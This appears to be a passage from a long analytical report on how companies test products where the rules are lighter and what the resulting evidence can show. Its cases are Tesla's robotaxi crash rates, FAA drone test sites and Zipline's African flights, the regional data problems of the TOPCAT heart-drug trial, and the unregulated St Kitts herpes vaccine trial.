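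Fourteen is a small number, and luck could have made it noticeably higher or lower. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the number over a fixed distance follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is m, the probability of exactly k crashes is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. The 95% range runs between the lowest and highest averages that fit reasonably well with a count of 14:

- If the true average were 7.65 crashes per 800,000 miles, a fleet would have 14 or more only 2.5% of the time. That average is one crash per 105,000 miles.
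- If it were 23.5, a fleet would have 14 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. That is one crash per 34,000 miles.

The "nearly four times" figure implies that human drivers crash about once every 220,000 miles. Even at the favourable end of the range, Tesla's cars would crash about twice as often as human drivers, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Missing mileage data is a bigger problem. The 800,000-mile figure is extrapolated from about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025, and it leaves out driving without paying passengers. The crash count still includes those trips, and some of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger aboard. If the cars drove one unpaid mile for every paid one, the true crash rate would be half the estimate.

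The definition of a crash matters just as much. Other road users caused six of the 14 crashes by hitting the Tesla, and one involved the dog. In the remaining seven, the Tesla hit something, which is one crash per 114,000 miles, with a 95% range from about 55,000 to 284,000 miles. The human figure now falls inside that range. But this comparison favors Tesla, because the human figure still includes drivers who did nothing wrong. Safety monitors may also have prevented some crashes, which would make the software look better than it is. On the other hand, Tesla's count includes a pedicab clipping a mirror, which a human driver might never report. The count of 14 was also provisional and did not include the remote operator's collision with the barricade in January.

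Tesla's own comparisons with human drivers have similar problems. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticise Tesla's safety claims for the driver-assistance version of its software in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla compared crashes of its own cars that set off an airbag with national figures for crashes that ended in a tow, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. If only one in three tow-away crashes set off an airbag, Tesla's crash rate would appear to be a third of an equally safe fleet's.

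Tesla made two other choices that also work in its favour. It compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features. It also counted a crash against the software only if the software was on within five seconds of the impact, compared with 30 seconds in the federal order. If a driver grabbed the wheel six seconds before a collision, the crash would not count against the software.

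Mileage was missing again in November 2026, when Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reported eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's service with the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi. Without the distance driven, the count doesn't show whether the service's safety record was good or terrible.

### Weaknesses in California's evidence

For years, California collected mileage alongside counts of disengagements, which are a poor measure of safety. A company could report fewer disengagements by improving its software, but also by choosing easier roads, classing more takeovers as routine, or employing drivers who waited longer before stepping in. Because a low count looked good, the reports gave companies a reason to discourage the caution that keeps testing safe. The DMV said the reports were not designed for comparing companies, but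 journalists had compared Uber with Waymo by their disengagements.

The DMV dropped disengagement reports in April 2026 because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under the rules in its Final Statement of Reasons, a company testing with a driver reports a takeover only if a malfunction or degraded performance prevented the system from driving reliably. This excludes many uninformative takeovers, but the company judges which ones qualify. In 2018, Uber's software was working as designed when it failed to predict that Elaine Herzberg would cross the road. If an alert operator had braked in time, Uber might have classed the takeover as a precaution and not reported it. Simulations like those in Waymo's 2020 paper avoid this problem, but California's new reports do not include them.

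California's new reports on hard braking should help determine who is at fault in a crash. According to research cited in the California State Assembly's paper, 58% of reported autonomous-vehicle crashes in the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The driver behind usually gets the blame, but a self-driving car that brakes for no good reason makes such crashes more likely. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, recalled its software in 2024 after a federal investigation of inappropriate hard braking. California now requires companies to report which object appeared to trigger each braking event, though only during testing and on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more. Texas lists no such requirement, so outsiders must rely solely on Tesla's narratives to judge whether its cars contributed to the crashes in which someone drove into them.

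Even strict rules depend on companies being honest. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

Companies can also keep the public from seeing what they tell a regulator. In January 2022, after someone filed a public-records request, Waymo sued the DMV to stop it releasing parts of Waymo's application for a deployment permit. Those parts covered, among other things, how the company handles emergencies and what it would do if a car left its permitted area. Waymo said they contained trade secrets, and a Sacramento judge sided with it the following month. The DMV had read the material before granting the permit, so the secrecy did not weaken its review, but nobody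 else could check whether that review was sound.

Waymo has nevertheless disclosed more about its results than the law requires. It publishes crash rates along with the miles behind them, and Grzelewski cites its claim of 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. Serious injuries allow a fairer comparison than minor damage because people are much more likely to report them. But Waymo chooses the human benchmark itself. David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. If the DMV publishes the mileage it now collects, outsiders will be able to calculate crash rates for every company on California's roads, whether or not the company publishes its own.

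## Delivery drones tested abroad and at American test sites

Drone companies can't get lighter rules by changing states, as a self-driving car company can by moving from California to Arizona, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees every flight in American airspace. A drone company that wants lighter rules has to leave the country or fit its flights into a less strictly regulated legal category.

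Delivery companies had a strong reason to look for other places to test. Drone delivery makes little commercial sense unless the drone can fly beyond its operator's line of sight, and the FAA has allowed such flights only case by case. On these flights the operator can't see nearby aircraft such as helicopters, so the company needs another way to avoid collisions, which engineers call "detect and avoid".

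### Amazon's tests abroad

In March 2015 Paul Misener, Amazon's vice president for global public policy, complained about the FAA to a Senate subcommittee. He said in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Misener, 2015) that Amazon had been testing delivery drones outdoors in several other countries, including the UK, with minimal regulatory approval, and that no foreign authority had made it wait more than one or two months. The authorities approved a category of drone, so Amazon could change its designs without asking again. He attributed this light treatment to the low risk of small drones, the experimental nature of the flights and the fairly rural test sites.

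The FAA took more than half a year to approve outdoor tests of one Amazon drone model. The approval came five days before the hearing, and by then Amazon had stopped flying that model in favor of newer designs. Amazon applied again the day after the approval. Misener added that the FAA's conditions were stricter than both the UK's and the American rules for hobbyists.

This supports the claim that slow approval pushed Amazon's tests abroad, but Misener was also lobbying for new rules and had reason to stress the contrast. Three months later, in *Drones*, Misener (2015) told a House committee that the FAA had streamlined its approvals and that Amazon was now testing in the United States too. Amazon was still testing abroad even after approvals became faster.

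Neither statement includes any results beyond the assurance that testing was going well. Misener did not mention the number of flights, the hours flown, any crashes or lost radio links, or any duty to report them to the foreign authorities. The company telling Congress that light rules worked also held the test data.

The foreign tests were useful to Amazon's engineers, who needed wind, rain and turbulence that their indoor laboratory in Seattle lacked. They would have been less useful to a regulator. If Amazon changed its designs quickly, each version may have flown only a few hours, and one version's record is weak evidence about the next. Rural sites also have few people whom a drone could hit and probably few aircraft to avoid.

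### What the American test sites recorded

Congress had already passed a law in 2012 requiring the FAA to set up test sites in the United States where companies could try out complex drone flights. Six sites opened in 2014 and a seventh in 2016. Public bodies such as universities and state agencies run them, and companies pay to use them. The FAA wanted data from the sites to help it decide how drones could safely share the sky with other aircraft.

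In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 14,917 logged flights in the programme from April 2015 to December 2018. The annual total peaked at 6,008 in 2016 and fell to 2,788 in 2018, partly because a new rule made many tests easier by letting licensed operators fly small drones by day, at low altitude and within sight, without asking the FAA each time. The rule took effect in August 2016. The sites did not have to log those flights, although the FAA asked them to. Whether a flight was logged could therefore depend on its legal category, even for the same drone at the same site.

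The database recorded details of each logged flight, such as its duration, the time of day, the type of drone, and whether the test involved complex operations such as flying beyond the operator's sight. It also covered accidents and lost control links. The FAA could have used these data to compare how often different models lost contact per hour flown, or to check whether accidents were more common at night. In 2016 it intended to analyse the data for trends and share them on dashboards, but three years later it still had no plan for the analysis.

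GAO found that the FAA had used test-site data directly in only "a few cases". One was a noise standard, for which the data came from a university research project at a site, not from the flight log. In early 2019, officials also planned to use the log to help decide on a package delivery application. The sites helped the FAA informally as well. After seeing the sites operate safely under broad permissions, officials felt confident enough to give other operators more flexibility. That is a sensible use of experience, but outsiders cannot check it as they could a published accident rate.

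### What the FAA did not collect or publish

Staff at three sites told GAO that they had other data that could help the FAA but that the agency did not collect. GAO does not list these data, but it says that flights beyond the operator's sight, which all seven sites had supported, could provide a basis for future standards. The National Academy of Sciences had complained in 2018 that the FAA had not identified which test-site data it needed for its risk assessments.

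An insurance company worked with the Virginia test site for over a year to show that it could safely inspect houses by drone. They ran dozens of experiments, including some on what to do if a drone suddenly loses power and could fall on someone. In November 2018 the FAA let the company fly over people and beyond the operator's sight in sparsely populated communities nationwide. The company produced this evidence because its permission depended on it. A log of flight times and accidents would have included little of the reasoning about safety.

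The FAA replied that the law limited what data it could request. It did not fund the sites' general operations, and officials said the Anti-Deficiency Act, a federal spending law, barred them from obtaining research data without paying for it, apart from the operating and safety data that flight permissions required. They could not make the sites hand over private customers' results. GAO accepted part of this objection and narrowed its recommendation to data the FAA had the authority to request.

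FAA officials were also wary of publishing more about the sites. They did not want to seem to promote particular sites, which would conflict with the agency's role as a regulator, or to imply that companies had to use one. They also worried about exposing the trade secrets of customers, some of whom did not want anyone to know they were testing. The FAA compiled a yearly fact book on the research but kept it internal, and it did not intend to publish its final report to Congress. GAO thought the agency could explain how the research informed its plans without revealing secrets. Of the 18 site users GAO interviewed, 13 said public information about the research was limited.

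GAO recommended that the FAA plan how to analyse its data and tell the public more about how the test sites informed its decisions. GAO's web page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) lists both recommendations as implemented that year. The FAA had issued an analysis plan in September 2020 and added descriptions of the programme's purpose and research areas to its website. GAO marked the first recommendation as implemented without waiting for the analysis itself, and neither recommendation required the FAA to publish accident rates.

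Much of the problem remained five years later. The National Academy of Public Administration's *FAA UAS and AAM Integration* (2025) found that the test sites' paying customers own their test data, often under nondisclosure agreements, and that Congress does not require them to publish results. Some companies were still testing abroad because it could be cheaper and faster, and because some countries made it easier to fly drones over people beyond the operator's sight.

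The same review suggests that funding terms can matter more than the test location in determining whether results are published. Under one programme, the FAA shared the cost of companies' tests at the sites but did not require publication. Only 3 of the first 12 awards led to a public report, though all 17 in the next two rounds did. A university consortium that also uses the sites has to publish its FAA-funded research, whatever its industrial partners prefer. A 2024 law directs the FAA to specify which data the sites should collect and how to remove identifying details so that the agency can receive the data more easily, but it doesn't require anyone to publish.

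### Zipline's record in Africa

Zipline, an American company, began delivering blood by drone in Rwanda in 2016 and expanded to Ghana in 2019. It could not have built a similar service in the United States in those years. GAO reported that by September 2019 the FAA had authorised only four companies to deliver packages for payment, all in limited locations.

In slides for a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization in May 2026, Zipline (2026) reported more than 2.3 million deliveries and 130 million miles of autonomous flight, with no injuries or deaths. These are the company's own figures and include its American flights.

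A record with no injuries does not prove that the risk is zero, but it does limit how large the risk could be. If each flight has the same probability p of injuring someone, the probability of no injuries in n flights is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a value of p close to 3/n, which statisticians use as a 95% upper limit:

- With 2.3 million flights, the limit is about one injury per 770,000 flights.
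- With 14,917 flights, the number logged at the American test sites, even a spotless record would give a limit of only about one per 5,000.

This is a strong argument for lenient venues. Small trials can't show that a rare accident is rare, and American rules would have kept Zipline's trials small. The calculation assumes that the company knows about every injury and that all the flights carry similar risk. The slides give no figures for crashes, near misses or lost links, and don't separate the flights by country.

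### How far foreign flights counted in American approvals

In 2020 Zipline asked to carry medical cargo in the United States under the rules for air carriers, according to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2020). The FAA approved Zipline as an air carrier in 2022. The agency also set design requirements for Zipline's Sparrow drone in *Airworthiness Criteria*.

The FAA set parallel requirements for another delivery drone, the Flirtey F4.5. *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022), published in the Federal Register, required the maker to show by test that a probable equipment failure would not make the drone go out of control or leave its permitted area. A long record of successful deliveries would not meet that requirement by itself, because it does not show what happens when a particular part fails.

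In 2023 Zipline asked the FAA to let it rely on its detect-and-avoid systems instead of visual observers, who watch the sky for other aircraft (FAA, *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; Zipline, Inc*, 2023). The FAA (2023) announced its approval that September for deliveries around Salt Lake City. In the announcement, the FAA said that data from these flights would inform future rules, but it did not mention Zipline's foreign flights.

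In the approval letter, the FAA gives a different reason for its decision. According to passages quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Authorizes Zipline for BVLOS Flights*, the agency had already granted UPS Flight Forward and Matternet exemptions "in circumstances similar in material respects". The FAA (2023) had announced the UPS approval, for deliveries with Matternet's M2 drone, only 12 days earlier. The FAA's stated reasoning therefore relies on precedent set by other companies, with no visible credit for Zipline's flights in Africa.

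They may still have helped indirectly. Years of daily flying let a company find faults, train staff and refine its procedures, which should make its application stronger. Officials may also have trusted an experienced operator more, even if they did not write this down.

The FAA has relied more openly on American flights. Before it let Zipline and its competitor Wing share airspace around Dallas, the companies took part in live testing with thousands of flights, according to 50skyshades' *FAA approves first commercial drone flights beyond visual line of sight*. The FAA's *UAS Integration-Supporting Statement A* explains that the agency also requires monthly flight reports as a condition of its approvals. FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* gives September 2025 as the expiry date of Zipline's 2023 exemption.

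In its 2026 slides, Zipline asks regulators to recognise international data and to stop restarting the approval process for every deployment. Amazon had similarly wanted to change its designs without new permission. Zipline's audience was South American, so its request was not aimed only at the FAA. Drug regulators already have written rules for accepting foreign trials.

### Risks the African flights could not measure

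FAA officials told GAO that testing abroad was not equivalent to testing in the United States, where the airspace is more congested. This is a good point, although it was also a convenient answer to complaints about slow approvals. A detect-and-avoid system gets a real test only when another aircraft comes near, so exposure should be measured in encounters rather than flights.

If a drone met another aircraft once in every 10,000 flights, a million flights would include about 100 encounters. Even if the drone handled all of them correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. In busier airspace, with an encounter every 100 flights, a 3% failure rate would mean a failed avoidance about every 3,300 flights. Most of these failures would not end in a collision, but a regulator would want to know about them. These numbers are invented, and Zipline's slides do not give the real ones.

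Population density is a less clear-cut objection. Rwanda is one of the most densely populated countries in Africa, so some of its drone flights crossed populated land. But the risk depends on how many people are under the route and near the delivery point. Dropping blood at a rural hospital is different from lowering a parcel into a suburban garden, where children or pets may be nearby.

For short trips, Zipline also uses a newer drone that lowers packages in a small delivery device instead of dropping them by parachute, as its long-range drone does. According to the company's timeline, its urban and suburban service, which began in Arkansas and Texas, has reached 350,000 commercial flights, only about 15% of the 2.3 million total. If none of those flights injured anyone, the upper limit on the injury rate would be about one per 117,000 flights. That is still useful evidence, but much weaker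 than the headline total suggests.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Operators still need a waiver or exemption to fly drones beyond their line of sight, and must show how they will detect and avoid other aircraft, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that the FAA's approvals for such flights rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts only seven drone operators with full air-carrier status.

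In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, known as Part 108, that would make it routine to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. By law it had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which had been under White House review since July. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still going on four days before the deadline.

Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. This requirement would not apply near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas. These exceptions cover many of the conditions for which Zipline's African flights could provide the least evidence. Elsewhere, the rule would shift some of the work of avoiding a collision from the drone to a pilot who may struggle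 to see it. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. GAO later found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

The government also wants more testing done at home. In 2026 it expanded BEYOND, a programme in which state, local and tribal governments work with companies on flights beyond the operator's sight. Announcing the expansion, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said new aviation technology should be "developed, tested and built right here in the United States." Routine permission for these flights would remove one reason to test abroad. But the FAA currently requires monthly flight reports as a condition of individual approvals, so a rule that replaces those approvals will need its own reporting requirement.

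## A heart-drug trial that gave different answers in different countries

Drug companies have been testing abroad for much longer than drone companies, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, reviews a great deal of foreign evidence. *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, covers the drugs and biologics (such as vaccines) that the FDA approved in fiscal 2008. Of the 121 applications with usable records, 80% included data from at least one foreign site, and 78% of all trial participants were abroad. A single Swedish trial with almost 83,000 people inflates the second figure, which was 57% for drugs alone.

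### Why companies test drugs abroad

The inspector general's report mentions lower costs as a reason to run trials abroad, along with access to more patients, which allows larger trials in less time. Some countries also require local trials before they approve a drug. In testimony to Congress, Bollyky (2026) adds that companies wanted patients who had not already received treatment, since other medicines can make a new one's effect harder to measure. Bollyky also points to a 2008 change in FDA rules that let companies submit foreign studies the agency had not reviewed in advance.

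Speed is still one attraction of running trials abroad. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) cites figures from Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, showing that companies waited an average of about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China between first approaching the regulator and getting permission to start a trial. The FDA has 30 days to review the formal application, so most of the American wait must come from preparation and consultation.

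A country where trials move faster doesn't necessarily have laxer rules, and in 2008 Western Europe supplied 58% of the foreign participants. But the FDA worries about leniency. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* quotes an FDA representative who wanted to remove any "perception or reality" that companies could cut corners by leaving the US.

### How few foreign sites the FDA inspected

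The FDA inspected 45 of the 6,485 foreign sites behind the 2008 approvals (0.7%) and 102 of the 5,459 American sites (1.9%). It sent nobody to 52 of the 72 countries involved, including Peru, which had 13,628 participants. Other governments sometimes did their own inspections but did not have to share the results with the FDA.

Inspections were rare everywhere, so the foreign rate seems to reflect an inspection system with little capacity, especially abroad, more than special neglect of foreign sites. The FDA also tended to choose sites with many participants, which is a sensible way to use a few inspectors.

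Newer figures do not show whether the gap has closed. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 609 inspections of clinical investigators, the doctors who run trials at each site, up from 437 in 2021, during the pandemic, but down from 681 in 2023. The FDA combines foreign and American inspections and does not give the number of sites, so these counts cannot be turned into a rate like the one for 2008. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* describes a similar recovery for research inspections of all kinds, from about 650 in fiscal 2021 to more than 1,000 in 2024.

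In a September 2026 statement, the FDA said it would inspect more foreign sites, including those running the earliest human trials, and publish more about cases where it could not get access to a site (Goodwin, *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data*, 2026).

### How TOPCAT found its patients

The TOPCAT trial shows what can go wrong at sites that nobody checks closely. The US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for the trial, which tested spironolactone, a drug that blocks the hormone aldosterone. Spironolactone was already known to help people whose hearts pump weakly. TOPCAT tested it in people with heart failure whose hearts still pumped out a near-normal share of their blood with each beat. Doctors call this heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, and they had no drug proven to improve its outcome.

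*Spironolactone for Heart Failure with Preserved Ejection Fraction* (Pitt, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial that enrolled 3,445 patients aged 50 or over at 233 sites in six countries between August 2006 and January 2012. Each patient received spironolactone or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The main outcome was death from cardiovascular causes, a cardiac arrest that the patient survived, or a hospital stay for heart failure. A committee at a Boston hospital checked every such event without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

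Nobody checked as carefully whether the patients had heart failure in the first place. The condition is hard to diagnose because its main symptoms, breathlessness and tiredness, have many other causes. Patients needed at least one sign and one symptom, plus either a hospital stay in the previous year that had largely involved treating heart failure or a blood test showing high levels of natriuretic peptides, which the heart releases when it is under strain. The Boston committee did not review the hospital stays.

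The trial started late, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Geographic Disparities*, and then enrolled patients quickly in Russia and Georgia. *Detection and Management of Geographic Disparities in the TOPCAT Trial*, an account of the monitoring board's work, explains that these two countries supplied most of the early patients. Those patients qualified mainly through hospital stays, because the blood test was not available there at first. By the end, the 45 sites in Russia and Georgia had enrolled an average of 37 patients each, compared with nine at the 188 sites in the Americas.

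### Different results in the two regions

Overall, the trial failed to show a statistically significant benefit. Patients on spironolactone had events at 89% of the rate of those on placebo (a hazard ratio of 0.89), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 1.04, so the data were compatible with no benefit. The results differed greatly between the two regions, however.

| | Americas | Russia and Georgia |
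|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,767 | 1,678 |
| Qualified through a hospital stay | 55% | 89% |
| Main outcome on placebo, per 100 patient-years | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Main outcome on spironolactone, per 100 patient-years | 10.4 | 2.5 |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.98) | 1.10 (0.79 to 1.51) |
| High potassium, spironolactone against placebo | 25.2% against 8.9% | 11.8% against 9.4% |

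The placebo rates are the most suspicious figures in the table, because spironolactone cannot have affected them. Patients on placebo in the Americas had events more than five times as often as those in Russia and Georgia. Pitt and colleagues note that medical practice differs between regions, including how readily doctors admit patients to hospital. Those differences cannot fully explain the gap, because deaths from any cause on placebo were also almost four times as common in the Americas. The median age there was 72, compared with 66 in Russia and Georgia, which must account for some of the difference.

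Bertram Pitt, the trial's lead investigator, suspected misdiagnosis. In the European Society of Cardiology's *Clinicians urged to consider spironolactone in HFPEF despite TOPCAT results* (2014), he said the event rate in Russia and Georgia resembled that of people with high blood pressure, not heart failure. He thought many of the patients there were short of breath because of obesity or lung disease.

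### Patients with no trace of the drug

Three years later, researchers found another problem in stored blood samples. The body turns spironolactone into canrenone, so a patient who has been taking the drug should have canrenone in their blood. In *Spironolactone Metabolites in TOPCAT*, de Denus, O'Meara and colleagues tested samples from participants who had reported taking the drug. They found no detectable canrenone in 30% of those from Russia, compared with 3% of those from the United States and Canada.

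The tests did not cover Georgia, and the samples were small. Modest (2017), a doctor writing on a BMJ blog, reports that they included 66 Russian patients and 76 North Americans, so the percentages represent about 20 people and two people respectively. With so few patients, the true Russian figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 43%, which is still far above the North American one.

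In the trial's own records, adherence had looked worse in the Americas than in Russia and Georgia. Eight months after joining, 22% of patients in the Americas had stopped taking their pills, compared with 7% in Russia and Georgia, where those who continued were on higher doses. The trial measured adherence by counting leftover pills, which cannot show whether someone swallowed the missing ones. An inspector who compared the pill counts with the patients' files might have thought the Russian sites were doing better than the American ones.

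Missing doses probably explain only part of the regional difference. If spironolactone had worked as well in Russia and Georgia as it appeared to in the Americas, but 30% of patients assigned to it never took it, the hazard ratio would have been about 0.87 (70% of patients at 0.82 and 30% at 1) rather than the observed 1.10. Many patients clearly did take the drug, because breast tenderness or enlargement, a known side effect, led 2.9% of those assigned to spironolactone in Russia and Georgia to stop early, compared with 0.4% on placebo. The rest of the difference could come from patients who did not have heart failure, chance, or both.

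### How pooling hid the difference

Pitt and colleagues published the regional event counts alongside the main result, and the regional hazard ratios followed. This lets anyone check how much the second region changed the overall answer. The standard method is to average the logarithms of the two hazard ratios, giving more weight to the more precise one. Each weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, which can be worked out from the confidence interval:

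- **Americas:** The logarithm of 0.82 is −0.198. The standard error is (ln 0.98 − ln 0.69) / 3.92 = 0.0895, so the weight is about 125.
- **Russia and Georgia:** The logarithm of 1.10 is 0.095. The standard error is (ln 1.51 − ln 0.79) / 3.92 = 0.165, so the weight is about 37.
- **Pooled:** (125 × −0.198 + 37 × 0.095) / (125 + 37) = −0.13, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.02.

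This is close to the published 0.89. The two figures differ slightly because the published one comes from analysing all the patients together and the regional figures are rounded.

Russia and Georgia had 49% of the patients but only 23% of the weight in the pooled result, because precision in this kind of trial depends mainly on the number of events rather than the number of patients. Only 149 of the 671 patients who had an event were in those two countries. That was still enough to change the trial's conclusion. If Russia and Georgia had matched the Americas' hazard ratio of 0.82, the pooled confidence interval would have run from 0.70 to 0.96, a clear benefit. If the drug had shown no effect there, the pooled hazard ratio would have been 0.86, with an upper confidence limit of 1.00, on the border of statistical significance.

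The rapid enrolment of 1,678 people in Russia and Georgia roughly doubled the trial's size but added relatively little information about heart failure. The trial's planners had calculated that they needed 551 patients with events for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in risk, and the Americas alone supplied 522 such patients.

### Hidden harms

Poor sites can also hide a drug's harms, because patients who do not take their pills do not get the side effects. Spironolactone can raise potassium to levels that disturb the heart's rhythm. In the trial as a whole, 18.7% of patients on the drug had high potassium at some point, compared with 9.1% on placebo, or about 10 extra cases per 100 patients. There were about 16 extra cases per 100 in the Americas and two per 100 in Russia and Georgia. A doctor in Chicago who relied on the overall figures would have underestimated the risk to patients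 there.

Signs of kidney trouble followed the same pattern. In the Americas, a blood marker called creatinine at least doubled, to above the normal range, in 17.8% of patients on spironolactone and 11.6% on placebo. In Russia and Georgia, this happened in 2.0% of patients on spironolactone and 2.1% on placebo.

A developer that needs to prove its product works has an incentive to avoid careless trial sites, because they make a real benefit harder to see. That incentive disappears when the developer only needs to show that the product causes no detectable harm. Missed doses and overlooked side effects both push the result towards "no difference", which is the result the developer wants from a safety test. TOPCAT's organisers were trying to find a benefit, so they had good reason to want reliable sites, but they still ended up with unreliable ones.

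### How much the regional analysis can prove

The table makes the case for discarding Russia and Georgia, and concluding that spironolactone works, look stronger than it is. Pitt and colleagues had planned in advance to test whether the drug's effect differed between regions, and the test gave p = 0.12. If the drug worked equally well everywhere, a regional difference at least this large would still appear about 12% of the time. The confidence interval for Russia and Georgia also includes 0.82, the estimate for the Americas, so the data from those countries do not rule out the same benefit there.

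Region was one of 22 subgroups that the researchers had planned to examine. With that many, chance alone would be expected to produce about one significant difference. The only significant difference was between patients who had qualified for the trial in different ways. Spironolactone appeared to help those who entered through the blood test (hazard ratio 0.65) but not those who entered through a hospital stay (1.01). This fits the suspicion about misdiagnosis but is not independent support for it, because most of the patients in Russia and Georgia had entered through a hospital stay.

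The researchers compared event rates between regions only after the unexpected results prompted them to. Dropping a group afterwards because the drug did not work in it is a reliable way to make a failed trial look successful. The placebo rates and the blood tests are better grounds for doubting the Russian and Georgian data, because neither depends on whether the drug prevented heart problems. They are strong evidence that something was wrong with the data, but weaker evidence that the 0.82 from the Americas is the drug's true effect.

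TOPCAT also does not show that lax national rules were to blame. Every site followed the same protocol, and a local ethics committee approved the trial at each one. The organisers needed patients and found them quickly in Russia and Georgia, and no evidence shows that they chose those countries to avoid scrutiny. The trial's own entry rules were lenient, since they admitted patients based on a hospital diagnosis that no one else reviewed. TOPCAT is still a clear case of site selection bias, whatever the reason for choosing the sites.

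### What the monitoring board knew

An independent board monitoring the results during the trial noticed that patients in Russia and Georgia had different characteristics and fewer events. It recommended shifting enrolment towards North America, along with other corrections. North America's share grew, but only to 43% of the final total. Blood-test results from Russia and Georgia, which became available later in the trial, suggested that patients there had mild heart failure or none.

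According to the American College of Cardiology's summary of the board's account, the differences were present from the first opportunity to observe them. Both countries had already enrolled many patients by the time anyone understood how serious the differences were. The account attributes the complete lack of effect in those countries to "more than the play of chance", a firmer conclusion than the interaction test supports on its own.

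The board did not specifically tell the steering committee, which ran the trial, the event rates in each country. According to the same account, that information might have led to earlier or stronger action. Monitoring boards usually keep interim results confidential so that early trends do not influence the people running a trial. But an event rate that combines both treatment groups does not show whether the drug is working, so the board could probably have shared each country's combined rate without much risk.

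The account recommends preventing one or two regions from dominating enrolment and setting strict entry criteria when a condition is hard to diagnose. It also suggests planning for a larger trial in case events are rarer than expected. These measures would take time and money, and saving both was among the reasons for recruiting abroad.

### Spironolactone since the trial

Pitt said in 2014 that he would prescribe spironolactone to these patients, given the lack of other treatments, as long as their doctors monitored potassium and kidney function. Modest reports that American guidelines later gave the drug a grade IIb recommendation, based on moderate evidence, which means that doctors may consider it. Concerns about the Russian and Georgian data contributed to that grade.

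The disagreement has continued. *The non-steroidal mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist finerenone and heart failure with preserved ejection*, a 2023 review, calls the role of spironolactone and similar steroid-based drugs in this condition "less clear" than in patients whose hearts pump weakly. *Use of Spironolactone for the Treatment of Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection*, from 2025, views the drug more favourably but relies on TOPCAT's results from the Americas.

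Researchers are still using the trial to look for the kinds of patients who benefit most from spironolactone. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, a 2026 reanalysis, links very poor kidney function to a larger benefit and diabetes to a smaller one. TOPCAT excluded people with severe kidney disease, so few of its patients can have had very poor kidney function. Diabetes was also more than twice as common among patients in the Americas as among those in Russia and Georgia, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of where a patient enrolled.

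## Medical trials outside regulators' review, and the rules for accepting their data

A 2016 trial on the Caribbean island of St Kitts had no ethics committee, whereas every TOPCAT site had a local one, even the sites that enrolled the wrong patients. In the St Kitts trial, William Halford, a professor at Southern Illinois University who was not a physician, injected 20 people with a live, weakened herpes virus, hoping to suppress their genital herpes.

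### The herpes vaccine trial on St Kitts

Halford learned in 2011 that he had a rare cancer, and he doubted he would live long enough to test his vaccine through the usual process. In 2015 he founded a company, Rational Vaccines, with Agustín Fernández, a former Hollywood filmmaker who helped pay for the trial. According to KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*, Halford took the trial offshore after he failed to get federal funding or an institutional review board, the ethics committee that American rules require for research on people. The investor Peter Thiel, a critic of the FDA, also backed the company, but Illinois Times reports that he invested after the trial.

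American and British volunteers with herpes were to receive three injections over three months in a house rather than a clinic, with $500 for anyone who finished. KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched ‘Rogue’ Trial* describes consent forms in which Halford acknowledged that he was flouting FDA rules.

Halford asked participants about their symptoms in interviews and questionnaires, and tested their blood for antibodies to the virus. In an interview with Bloom in *Herpes Vaccines*, he argued that a placebo effect could not produce antibodies. That is probably right, but antibodies show only that the immune system responded, and patients can have that response without getting better. He had not measured viral shedding, the release of virus that makes people contagious, and called his prediction of a 10- to 100-fold reduction "little more than speculation".

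Rational Vaccines announced the results in *First Ever Human Trial of a Live Attenuated Functioning Therapeutic Herpes Vaccine* (2016), two months after the last injections. All 17 people who had received three shots rated the vaccine above antiviral drugs, and on average they reported 3.2 times fewer days with symptoms per month than in their past years on those drugs. People tend to volunteer for a trial when their illness is at its worst, so some would have improved anyway.

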